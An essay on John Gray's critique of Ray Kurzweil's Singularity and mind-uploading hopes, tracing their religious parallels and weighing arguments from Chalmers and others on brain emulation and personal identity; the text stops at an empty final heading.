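# John Gray on Silicon Valley techno-utopianism and the hope of a Singularity

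## What does Silicon Valley hope for, and who is John Gray to object?

John Gray is an English political philosopher and one of the best-known living critics of the idea of progress. Since at least 2011 he has argued, in books, newspapers and magazines, that the hope of using computers to escape death is a religious hope presented as science. Many people in and around Silicon Valley, the centre of the American technology industry, hold some form of that hope. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a pioneering reading machine for the blind in the 1970s and is now an AI Visionary at Google, has set out the most detailed version. He expects people to merge with artificial intelligence by about 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. Gray does not think that machines are incapable of thought, but he thinks that the merger will not give its believers what they want from it.

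### Kurzweil's timetable

The word "Singularity" is older than Kurzweil's use of it. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, traces it to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised it, which Honigmann (2024) dates to 1993 in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*. The mechanism behind the idea comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, with which Gray (2023) opens his essay *The human era is ending*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

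Kurzweil has changed his definition of the Singularity. In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he treats the merger of people and machines as "just the precursor". The Singularity itself would come when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for an unenhanced human mind to follow. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he uses the term for the merger itself, when people extend their brains with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He kept the date of 2045 throughout. The change matters for Gray's critique because he disputes the claim that the merger makes about what will become of us, whereas Good's intelligence explosion could happen without any human taking part.

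Kurzweil's case for the date starts from a chart of how much computing a dollar buys. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he reports that in 1939 one dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations per second, and that it now buys half a trillion. That is about 75 quadrillion times as much, or roughly one doubling every eighteen months for more than eighty years, through war and recession. Kurzweil explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier because engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. When one way of building computers reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and so far engineers have found one. The "law" is a generalisation from that record and doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will arrive on time.

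Kurzweil needed two more estimates to get from cheap computing to human-level AI. In 2005 he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by 2020. For the software, he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail and have working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. He concluded that AI would reach human level by the end of the 2020s. In 1999 he had already predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which.

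Much of this turned out differently. In 2005 Kurzweil described the power of information technology per dollar as doubling about every year, which would have multiplied it by about a quarter of a million by 2023. His 2024 book gives the actual figure as 11,200. By his own numbers, a thousand dollars still buys less than a tenth of his 10¹⁶ calculations. Engineers got their most capable systems by training large language models on enormous quantities of text, rather than by modelling the brain region by region, and they spent far more than a thousand dollars doing it.

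And yet the date has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Kurzweil recalls that Stanford University convened a conference of experts over his 1999 prediction, and that four in five of them thought human-level AI at least a century away. A survey of experts in 2018 still pointed to about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had come down to 2029. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024) adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, once expected the thing to take much longer and have since changed their minds. (The same profile records a plain miss: Kurzweil once forecast that people would do most of their writing by dictation by 2009.)

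In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher, judges that the evidence for sophisticated cognition in AI systems is growing quite rapidly. Ball (2026) titles his piece *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, yet describes the hopes around AI as a "hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism".

Kurzweil also makes predictions about human bodies, which the computing chart supports much less well. He predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He estimates that people who are careful about their health now gain back about four months from medical advances for each year they live, so they lose only eight. Once the gain reaches twelve months, their remaining life expectancy stops falling. His date for this varies slightly.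 Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, says around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people"; elsewhere he gives a range from 2029 to 2035, and in July 2026 Ynetnews reported 2032. He expects AI systems to test treatments on simulated patients in hours, where trials now take years, and then, in the 2030s, robots the size of blood cells to destroy pathogens and correct the chemistry of the blood. People would no longer have to die of old age, though they would still die in accidents and disasters.

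This step rests on a premise Kurzweil stated in 2005, that everything of importance will eventually become information technology. If medicine is an information technology, it should share computing's repeated doublings. If it is not, faster computers may help a great deal without making years of life grow exponentially. The gerontologists whose doubts Ynetnews reports point out that the large gains of the twentieth century came mostly from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and better infant survival, and that progress has since slowed in the longest-lived countries. Saving a child adds decades of life, but a ninety-year-old saved from one chronic disease still has the others. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. One missed forecast doesn't refute his theory, but it is discouraging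 because it was a dated prediction about exactly the matter in dispute.

Kurzweil expects the merger in the late 2030s, when tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in distant data centres. He predicts that the digital part of each person's thinking will grow exponentially while the biological part stays as it is, so most of the thinking will soon be digital. Eventually the digital part will be able to model the biological part completely, and people will back themselves up as they now back up their files. This is a form of mind uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer in the hope that the person continues there. Whether a mind restored from such a backup after the body's death would be the same person is, Kurzweil says, "not a scientific question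 but a philosophical one", which he leaves for people now alive to grapple with.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how the 2005 book arrives at 2045 as the date of the Singularity. The book projects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. With about 10¹² dollars spent on computing each year, humanity would be adding at least 10²⁶ calculations per second annually. If the trend continues, Kurzweil estimates that the new machines built in 2045 alone will have a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. The choice of date also depends on what AI Impacts describes as a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. The date therefore marks when computing capacity would reach a threshold Kurzweil chose, and his expectations about blood-cell robots and the survival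 of the person need separate support.

Kurzweil promises that, if things go right, there will be an end to poverty, to death from old age and to most disease. He also gives a chapter of the 2024 book to the dangers, including engineered pandemics and self-replicating machines, and warns that if humanity mishandles them "our very survival is in question".

### The placards at Google

Kurzweil is the most systematic exponent of transhumanism, a wider movement whose members want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and death. Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, illustrates the movement with a scene from Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, a book of encounters with transhumanists. In February 2014 a group of them gathered outside Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, in what one report called the first transhumanist street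 action in the United States. In Gray's retelling, their placards read "Immortality now!" and "Google, please, solve death". They wanted the company to fund research into uploading the contents of the brain.

Gray chose this example because the petitioners had good reason to appeal to Google. The company was already putting substantial money into extending life, and in 2012 it had hired Kurzweil, who had long been associated with both uploading and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them. Google did not hire him to abolish death. Ynetnews describes his job as work on machine learning and language processing, which is ordinary business for a search company. Still, Google was evidently willing to give a senior post to someone who expected to see death abolished.

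The people in Gray's essay range from the prominent to the forlorn. Max More, an Oxford-educated philosopher, wants to replace the human body with a robot controlled by an uploaded mind. Zoltan Istvan campaigned for president of the United States in 2016 in a bus made to look like a coffin. Similar hopes are also found much closer to the AI laboratories, so Gray has not just picked on eccentrics. TIME reports that Kurzweil's books helped inspire Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at Anthropic, to devote their careers to AI. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer better known for warning that AI may kill everyone, on his ambitions, which include perfect health and immortality.

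These people all believe that the lasting evils of human life are technical problems, a belief usually called techno-utopianism, but their views otherwise differ. Gray's April 2026 review for the New Statesman portrays Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, as a man who wants to understand the universe and use AI to benefit humanity, with little apparent interest in money or power. He sees AI as a "meta-tool" with which humans can surpass themselves. That is very different from demanding immortality on a placard, and an argument against that demand may not apply to him.

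### Gray's three convictions

Gray comes from a working-class family in South Shields, on the north-east coast of England, as Sydney Review of Books' *Prophet of gloom* recounts. He was born in 1948, the same year as Kurzweil. He taught at Oxford and then at the London School of Economics, where he was Professor of European Thought until he retired in 2008. In the 1980s he was sympathetic to the free-market right, but by the late 1990s he was attacking global capitalism as another utopia. General readers know him mostly as a reviewer and essayist for the New Statesman, a British political weekly, where many of his remarks on AI first appeared in book reviews. Because each review follows the book it discusses, Gray's argument is scattered across them, and he seldom answers an opponent at length.

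The pieces are consistent because they rest on a few convictions that he set out in *Straw Dogs* (2002) and has hardly changed since. The first is that humans are animals. Almost everyone with a scientific education would agree, but Gray thinks few of them mean it. He observes in *Straw Dogs* that nobody expects gorillas or whales to take charge of their destiny as a species, and asks why we should expect it of ourselves. He also doubts that humans are, or could ever become, rational animals. This conviction counts against the Singularity's promise of surviving death, because if a person is a particular living animal, it is hard to see what would be left to rescue once the animal had died. But it also leaves room for thinking machines, since if there is nothing exalted about human thought, there is no obvious reason why only humans should have it.

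The second conviction is that knowledge accumulates while gains in ethics and politics can be lost. Gray agrees that knowledge accumulates. In an interview with Jones (2011), in *Human Quest For Immortality*, he calls progress in dentistry real, citing Thomas De Quincey's remark from the 1820s that toothache made up a quarter of human suffering. But he says human nature does not improve. He remembers hearing that photocopiers would destroy tyranny, yet the tools that let people talk to one another also let governments listen in. His standard example of a lost gain concerns torture, which liberal states had officially renounced but the United States took up again after 2001.

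This is his main disagreement with Kurzweil, whose chart records accumulating knowledge and contains no point that Gray couldn't accept. Kurzweil also argues that better technology has improved lives over the long run, with more people able to read and fewer infants dying at birth. Gray can accept this too. He claims that such gains are reversible, which can be neither refuted by a list of improvements nor proved by a list of reversals. Honigmann, who has no stake in Gray's philosophy, finds the same gap in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil responds to 3D-printed guns that scanners cannot detect by calling for "a thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies", and Honigmann judges him "a master of all sciences except politics".

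Gray's third conviction is that the secular faith in progress descends from monotheism. People who stopped believing in God went on believing that history was heading towards salvation. In *Seven Types of Atheism* he calls this "a continuation of monotheism by other means", and the review *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024) applies the phrase to Kurzweil. Gray objects to using science as a substitute for religion, but he isn't defending a rival faith. "I'm not a believer, but I'm friendly to religion," he told Jones.

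He has pressed these objections in nine texts over fifteen years:

- **2011:** *The Immortalization Commission*, a book on Victorian spiritualists and on the Bolshevik thinkers who hoped that science would defeat death
- **2011:** an essay in the Guardian drawn from that book
- **2015:** *The Soul of the Marionette*, a short book on human freedom
- **February 2017:** a review of Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, in the New Statesman's issue of 15 February
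- **April 2017:** *Dear Google, please solve death*, the review of O'Connell
- **2018:** *Seven Types of Atheism*
- **August 2023:** *The human era is ending*, an essay on superintelligent machines
- **October 2025:** a review of Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, in the New Statesman
- **April 2026:** the New Statesman review of Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis

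## Why does Gray call the Singularity a religious idea?

Gray calls the Singularity religious because he thinks Kurzweil presents a hope of being saved as a forecast, not simply because he finds the idea foolish. Gray (2018), in *Seven Types of Atheism*, describes religion as "an attempt to find meaning in events, not a theory", and adds that for most people it has consisted of practices more than beliefs. He objects both to using science as a substitute for religion and to creationism, which makes the opposite mistake. Augustine, he told Jones, had the sense to read Genesis as a myth, whereas creationists offer it as a theory and pit it against biology. In his view, Kurzweil also confuses myth with theory. Gray supports this mainly with the history of people who made the same mistake before.

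### The séance and the refrigerator

*The Immortalization Commission* opens on 16 January 1874, with Charles Darwin at a séance in his brother's London house. Jones reports that Darwin found it "hot and tiring" and left before the sparks and the rising chairs. The novelist George Eliot and the psychologist Francis Galton stayed longer but were also unconvinced. According to Gray, all three worried that spiritualism would hold up the advance of scientific materialism.

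If humans were just another kind of animal, as Darwin's theory implied, and had no immortal soul, then nothing of them survived death. Spiritualism appealed to many educated Victorians who could not bear this but had stopped believing in heaven. Some of them, including the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, his friend Frederic Myers and the future prime minister Arthur Balfour, looked for evidence of an afterlife by what they took to be scientific methods. In one long project, mediums wrote down words that seemed to come from the dead, and researchers searched different mediums' writings for fragments that fitted together. If two mediums who had not conferred each produced half of a message, perhaps a third mind had composed it. Tenner's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* reports Gray's own explanation, that the mediums were projecting a shared philosophy and culture onto the page.

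Several of the group had lost close relatives as well as their faith. *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011), a review by the Christian think tank Theos, quotes Gray's judgement that the experiments "became a vehicle for unresolved personal loss". Some members planned the birth of a messiah, supposedly with help from the dead. Two of them, each married to someone else, had a son, Henry Coombe-Tennant, and told him nothing of the plan. He became a Guards officer, then a spy, and finally a Catholic monk.

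The Russians in the second half of the book wanted to abolish death, while the English had only looked for evidence of life after it. The God-builders were Bolshevik intellectuals who wanted the revolution to turn human beings into gods, "an enterprise that includes the abolition of death", in Gray's words as quoted in Ribbonfarm's *The Quest for Immortality* (2011). They included the novelist Maxim Gorky, the Soviet education minister Anatoly Lunacharsky and the trade minister Leonid Krasin. Much of their thinking came from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox mystic who believed that science would one day resurrect everyone who had ever lived. A related movement, cosmism, promoted space travel as a path to immortality, and its 1920 manifesto contained the slogan "Dead of the world, unite!" Gray quotes the rocket engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who summed up cosmism as "the perfection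 of man and the liquidation of all imperfect forms of life".

When Lenin died in January 1924, Krasin and Lunacharsky were leading members of the Immortalization Commission, which organised his funeral and gave Gray's book its title. Krasin imported a refrigerator from Germany and tried to freeze the corpse. Gray writes in *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?* that Krasin hoped someone could later bring Lenin back to life. Condensation made the body decay faster, and embalmers took over. Lenin had always kept his distance from the God-builders.

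Gray puts Kurzweil at the end of this line. The Singularity, he told Jones, is "essentially a resurfacing of this dream" of using science to escape the world that science had revealed. He admits that scientific knowledge has grown greatly, that interest has moved from freezing bodies to copying minds, and that the Californians love capitalism, whereas the Russians expected to conquer death through a planned economy. He finds the similarities just as strong, however. Fedorov wanted to raise everyone from the dead, but his followers cared chiefly about exceptional people such as Lenin, and an expensive cure for ageing would also reach a few people first. Fedorov acknowledged his debt to Christianity, while the Americans seem less aware of theirs. Gray thinks the Singularity recycles the apocalypse that some American Christians expect. He calls the ascent of minds into cyberspace "a high-tech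 Rapture", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world's last troubles.

Gray's history is entertaining, but it gives his argument too little support. *Book Review*, on the BMJ's medical ethics blog, objects that the English chapter concerns six or seven people whose activities were not even pseudoscientific, and that Gray leaves his claim about the Singularity "woefully underargued". Tenner thinks Gray wants to discredit modern immortalists by "tainted lineage", linking them to ineffectual English predecessors and to Soviet carnage.

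Gray's argument is weaker where it links the God-builders to mass killing. He writes that countless people died "so that a new humanity could be free of death". Jones takes a milder claim from the book, that the God-builders did not directly cause the mass killings but that their readiness to experiment on human beings went hand in hand with the terror. Lenin and Stalin both scoffed at the God-builders, so the milder claim seems to be about as much as the facts support. The English half of the book helps Gray more because it shows that clever and careful people can mistake what they long for for something they have discovered. But two failures chosen by a critic do not show how often that happens.

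Kurzweil also differs from Krasin. In 2011 Gray reviewed *Transcend*, a health manual that Kurzweil wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, for The New York Review of Books, and found nothing in Kurzweil's work to suggest that he knew the mystical traditions his ideas resembled. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, is more suspicious. He compares Kurzweil with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who tried to reconcile Catholicism with evolution. Both men divide cosmic history into six stages. The first three match well (matter, then life, then brains), but almost any history of the universe would list them in that order because that is how they happened. The fourth stage is humankind for Teilhard and technology for Kurzweil. The similarity between their endings is more telling, since Teilhard expected human thought to form a web around the earth and then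 a cosmic consciousness, which he called the Omega Point, and Kurzweil expects the Singularity and then a universe that "wakes up".

Wiley thinks Kurzweil can hardly have missed Teilhard, whom *Wired* magazine rediscovered in the 1990s, and finds it revealing that *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions him. But silence is also what one would expect from a man who had not read Teilhard. Better support for a religious ancestry comes from nearer home. The Immanent Frame (2026) places AI enthusiasm in what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology", and traces Silicon Valley's version back to the Californian counterculture. That would give Kurzweil's readers a religious inheritance without requiring any of them to have heard of Fedorov. (The 2024 review that applied Gray's phrase about monotheism to Kurzweil is no help here, because it takes the diagnosis from Gray.)

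### Techno-monotheism and the trapped spark

Gray gives two accounts of which religion the Singularity continues, and one is monotheism. In *Seven Types of Atheism* he discusses the movement under the heading "Transhumanism as techno-monotheism", in a chapter on people who have made a religion out of science. He thinks two monotheist ideas have outlived the belief in God. One, which he says polytheists never held, is that humanity is a single agent pursuing common goals through history. Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* that humankind "as a collective" would seek godlike powers. In his 2017 New Statesman review, Gray replies that "humanity" cannot become God, because all that exists is a great many human animals with old enmities.

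The other surviving idea is that the process ends in one supreme mind. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, Gray (2026) says that people who look to AI for salvation are searching for *deus absconditus*, the hidden God who has withdrawn from the world. Gray himself expects many rival machine minds. Kurzweil makes this religious reading easy. In passages that Gray quotes in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit" and that evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God". Kurzweil adds elsewhere that the universe never quite reaches that point, but he could have chosen other words if he did not want people to call his forecast religious.

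In his second account, Gray compares the hope of a Singularity to Gnosticism. Ancient Gnostics held that a lesser god, ignorant or malign, had made or ruled the material world, and that human souls could escape from it through knowledge. Transhumanists, as Gray describes them, believe that we are "sparks of consciousness" which can detach themselves from decaying flesh. He regards this as mysticism and finds it odd in people who call themselves materialists. Gray makes a much broader claim in *The Soul of the Marionette*. "Gnosticism has conquered the world", he writes in a passage quoted by Law & Liberty, and he identifies it with "belief in the liberating power of knowledge". By that definition, anyone who expects good things from education or vaccines could be a Gnostic. The narrower definition, in which consciousness escapes the body, is the relevant one for mind uploading.

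Gray's comparison with Gnosticism needs some care. The New Republic's *Bad Faith* doubts that he should call Jacobins and Bolsheviks Gnostics when they believed in neither an evil creator nor a distant true God. Transhumanists fit the label better. Max More's manifesto, written as a letter to Mother Nature, proposes amendments to the human species and rejects the "tyranny" of ageing and death. Kirkus Reviews' *The Soul of the Marionette* quotes Gray as saying that the Gnostic creator "was at best a blunderer", and More treats Nature in much the same way.

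Gray's other example, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, fits Gnosticism less well. In an extract from Gray's book that Callahan (2015) reproduces in *A Vision of the Future*, Gray offers Bernal as proof that Gnostic ideas run through modern science. In 1929 Bernal imagined a distant humanity that had become masses of atoms communicating by radiation and might finally resolve itself into light. But Bernal also says that consciousness itself might end or vanish along the way, whereas Gnostics believe the spark of consciousness is the one thing that must escape the material world.

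The idea may have a more recent source. Smith-Ruiu (2025), in *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death*, says that Silicon Valley's immortalists all follow John Locke, who argued in 1690 that consciousness makes each of us the self we are. They "do not want to be remembered; they want to be remembering", and they want to prolong the life of a liberal individual. If Smith-Ruiu is right, someone could arrive at the idea of uploading from a standard position in modern philosophy, without any horror of matter.

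Gray's two diagnoses conflict as doctrines. Orthodox Christians believe that God made the material world and will raise the body, and Gray notes that Jesus promised his disciples the resurrection of their flesh. Gnostics wanted to be free of matter. The diagnoses fit together better if each applies to a different part of the programme. Krasin's refrigerator and modern cryonics recall the resurrection of the body, while uploading recalls the Gnostic idea of a spark escaping matter. Kurzweil's awakened universe plays the role of the one God.

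In 2011 Gray noticed a tension in Kurzweil's vision, since a cosmic consciousness would seem to extinguish the separate people whom uploading was supposed to save. Gray remarks that the old mystics understood this and tried to shed their individuality first, whereas transhumanists expect to become immortal on their own terms. Kurzweil could answer that a universe full of intelligence could contain many minds, and the computing trends he cites don't imply otherwise.

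Bottum, reviewing *The Soul of the Marionette*, complains that Gray is half a Gnostic himself, since he accepts that we live in material squalor and rejects only the way out. This seems unfair, given that Gray told Jones that the transience of our lives "is one of the things that makes it valuable". A more serious worry is that Gray has so many religions to choose from that a match of some kind was always likely. His essay in The New York Review of Books finds likenesses to Platonism, Gnosticism, apocalyptic myth, theosophy and process theology, as well as to Teilhard. And because Gray holds that religions have no common essence, only family resemblances, an idea needs very little to count as religious.

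### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Even if Gray is right that the idea of the Singularity descends from religion, Kurzweil could still be right about the future. Gray writes in The New York Review of Books that the affinities by themselves "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments". Calling an idea religious may mean that it descends from religion, resembles it, or meets the same need, and a true belief could do all three. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. His theory looked much like Genesis and may have comforted him, but astronomers settled whether it was true by observing the sky.

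The New Republic's review responds to Gray with "So what?", since Christianity pervaded Western culture for more than a thousand years and its traces are bound to turn up everywhere, including in atheism. The review also borrows the historian Peter Gay's phrase "the fallacy of spurious persistence" for claiming continuities that are false or exaggerated. Genealogies of Modernity's *The Monotheism of John Gray* (2019) compares Gray's method to telling someone that they always disagree with you. If they deny it, they have proved your point, and in the same way an atheist who fights Christianity only shows Gray how Christian he still is. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gray does name unbelievers who escaped Christian thinking, such as the philosopher George Santayana and the novelist Joseph Conrad. But it is hard to see how Kurzweil could join them without giving up his forecast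 of the Singularity.

Gray makes better use of the comparison with religion when he treats it as a reason to check Kurzweil's premises. In *The New York Review of Books* he identifies three that science cannot establish. Kurzweil assumes that evolution has a purpose, though Darwin's theory does not require one. He then equates its supposed goal, increasing "order", with progress, which is a value judgement. Finally, he claims that the purpose of our own lives is to promote it. Kurzweil could drop all three premises and keep his computing chart, but he would lose much of his reason for telling people to welcome the future he predicts from it. Theos accuses Gray of a similar mistake for claiming that Darwinism "cannot be reconciled with any idea of a post-mortem world". The criticism is fair because natural selection does not settle whether an afterlife exists, and Gray himself records in *Seven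 Types of Atheism* that some psychical researchers thought of the afterlife as another part of the natural world.

The psychical researchers also point to an argument that does not depend on ancestry. People who are grieving or afraid of death tend to believe in survival whether or not it happens, so their belief is poor evidence for it. Kurzweil is open about this motive. Business Standard's *Robots in your veins* (2024) describes his conversation with a chatbot trained on the writings of his father, a composer who died in 1970. Kurzweil calls it "the first step in bringing my father back", a hope Sidgwick's friends would have understood. His forecast also deserves closer scrutiny because it has medicine beginning to outpace ageing when he would be in his eighties, just in time to save him.

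But some of Kurzweil's evidence, such as his record of computing prices, can be checked regardless of what he wants. Suspicion of his motives should therefore count most against his claims about ageing and the survival of a backed-up person, where the evidence is thinnest. It should count least against his predictions about the growth of machine intelligence, because forecasters with no evident wish to live forever have moved towards his dates. Murphy, a transhumanist who has replied to Gray directly, adds that history does not move along without people acting to change it. This is a fair distinction between technology and prayer, since people who hope for a technology can help to bring it about by funding research. Gray's motives can be questioned too. Tenner expects Kurzweil's admirers to read Gray's book as "the desperate expression of a doomed outlook", and someone who has accepted death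 may not want to believe that it can be avoided.

In 2023 Gray compared Kurzweil's hope with the fear in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that superintelligent machines could cause human extinction. He heard unmistakable echoes of religion and found it "tempting to read this as a clash between rival apocalyptic myths". He decided against that reading because Barrat is "rigorously empirical" about his reasons for alarm. Gray singled out the fact that the designers of ChatGPT do not understand how its capabilities developed. That is a good reason to worry about control, but it falls far short of showing that the machines will wipe us out, so Gray was being generous. Kurzweil's eighty-year price series is at least as empirical, though it also falls well short of supporting his conclusion. If Gray takes Barrat's reasons seriously despite the religious echoes, he should take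 Kurzweil's seriously too.

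## Can a mind leave the body, and can a machine have one?

Kurzweil hopes to outlive his body by continuing to exist in a computer. Gray thinks a person could not do this. He does think a computer could one day have a mind, and he sees no contradiction, because a conscious machine need not be someone who has lived before.

### A thinned-out cartoon

In an interview with Big Think, Gray says he understands Kurzweil to be proposing that engineers program elements of a person's conscious mind into a computer, where that mind could create as many virtual bodies as it liked. He objects that most of a person isn't conscious. He thinks much of our artistic and intellectual creativity comes from parts of ourselves that we cannot observe, so a copy of the conscious part would be "a poor sort of thinned-out cartoon of the person". He would turn down this kind of immortality, but he sees nothing inherently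 wrong with the longer healthy life that the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey hopes to bring about, and might well accept it.

The objection does not apply to the usual plan for uploading. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes one version in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how the neurons behave. Nobody would have to decide which parts were conscious. If a forgotten childhood fright still shapes someone's behaviour, it presumably does so through the brain, so a complete enough scan would copy its influence too.

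Gray's objection does apply to a simpler technique, rebuilding people from what they left behind. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Kurzweil's chatbot of his father is also a simulation, and "thinned-out cartoon" describes it well.

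Gray could also restate his point about the unconscious as one about the body. In his review of O'Connell, he asks whether having a body is accidental to the mind or an integral part of being human. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation would need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or even the whole body. But engineers could in principle model these too, so the restated objection would show that uploading is harder but not that it is impossible.

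Copying even a fly's mind into a computer is very hard. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit-fly brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its own connections, which would be a serious defect if people hoped to live on this way after death.

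The closest thing to a model of a human brain is a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it had the full 86 billion neurons, but the team extrapolated their wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and the model ran so slowly that simulating five minutes of brain activity would take ten hours. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

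Stanford University has also announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Non-invasive scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the twin would not be an upload of any of those people. Schons thinks an emulated human brain is likely within the next few decades, whereas Kurzweil had expected working models of every brain region by now.

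### BioDave and DigiDave

Gray doubts that even a successful transfer would save anyone. The upload might have no awareness and be only "a spectral app" made out of information from the brain. He invokes the Roman poet Lucretius, for whom the mind is material and dies with the body. But a defender of uploading can be a materialist too. Functionalists hold that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. They agree that a mind always needs some matter, but not that it must always be the same matter. Gray's reminder that cyberspace consists of physical machines is therefore consistent with their view.

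*Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* attributes to Kurzweil the view that a chatbot that acts exactly like you is you. Functionalists don't have to hold such a crude view. Chalmers requires the internal causal organisation to match as well as the behaviour, and a chatbot can imitate someone's conversation without sharing that organisation.

Chalmers argues that a replica of this kind would be conscious by imagining tiny robots that replace a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person would behave as before and keep claiming to be conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have ended a full inner life. If it faded, the person would sincerely insist that nothing had changed even as their experience shrank, perhaps to black and white. Chalmers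 finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would stay.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, denies that anybody could make even the first replacement. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste left by their own metabolism, so he thinks a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too. This seems too quick, because the substitute only has to fire when the living neuron would have fired, and it might manage that by calculating the build-up of waste without producing any. Still, Chalmers assumes a perfect match. If engineers could manage only an approximate one, the person's behaviour might change as neurons were replaced, and a change in consciousness would be easier to believe.

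Seth and Chalmers both note that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Seth thinks that a simulated brain, however detailed, would feel nothing unless consciousness is itself a kind of computation. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and neither example can settle that.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same conscious states as you, but if you were killed, the twin's survival would not mean that you had survived. Chalmers illustrates the difficulty with a man called Dave, whose brain is uploaded without being damaged. This leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave is only a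 copy while BioDave lives, why would destroying BioDave turn DigiDave into Dave? Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer that Dave has split, and survives as both without being identical to either.

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts with replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. After 100 months nothing biological remains. If no single month's replacement kills him, he seems to have survived all of it. Speeding the process up from years to hours and then to seconds adds no obvious point at which he dies, so perhaps he would survive instant replacement too. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces every plank over the years is arguably still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy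 his brain to copy it.

Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Of these, 38 per cent said the traveller survives and 31 per cent said the traveller dies. Among those who held a biological view of personal identity, 70 per cent said the traveller dies. Gray's conviction that humans are animals puts him closest to this last group. It does not settle the question, because someone could believe that people are animals and still think that memory and character are what matter in survival.

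Kurzweil's scheme would add artificial neurons to a working brain over many years, which is somewhat like gradual replacement, and would restore a dead person from a backup, which is copying. Gray's doubt about identity is a much stronger objection to the backup than to the added neurons.

### Keeping the power on

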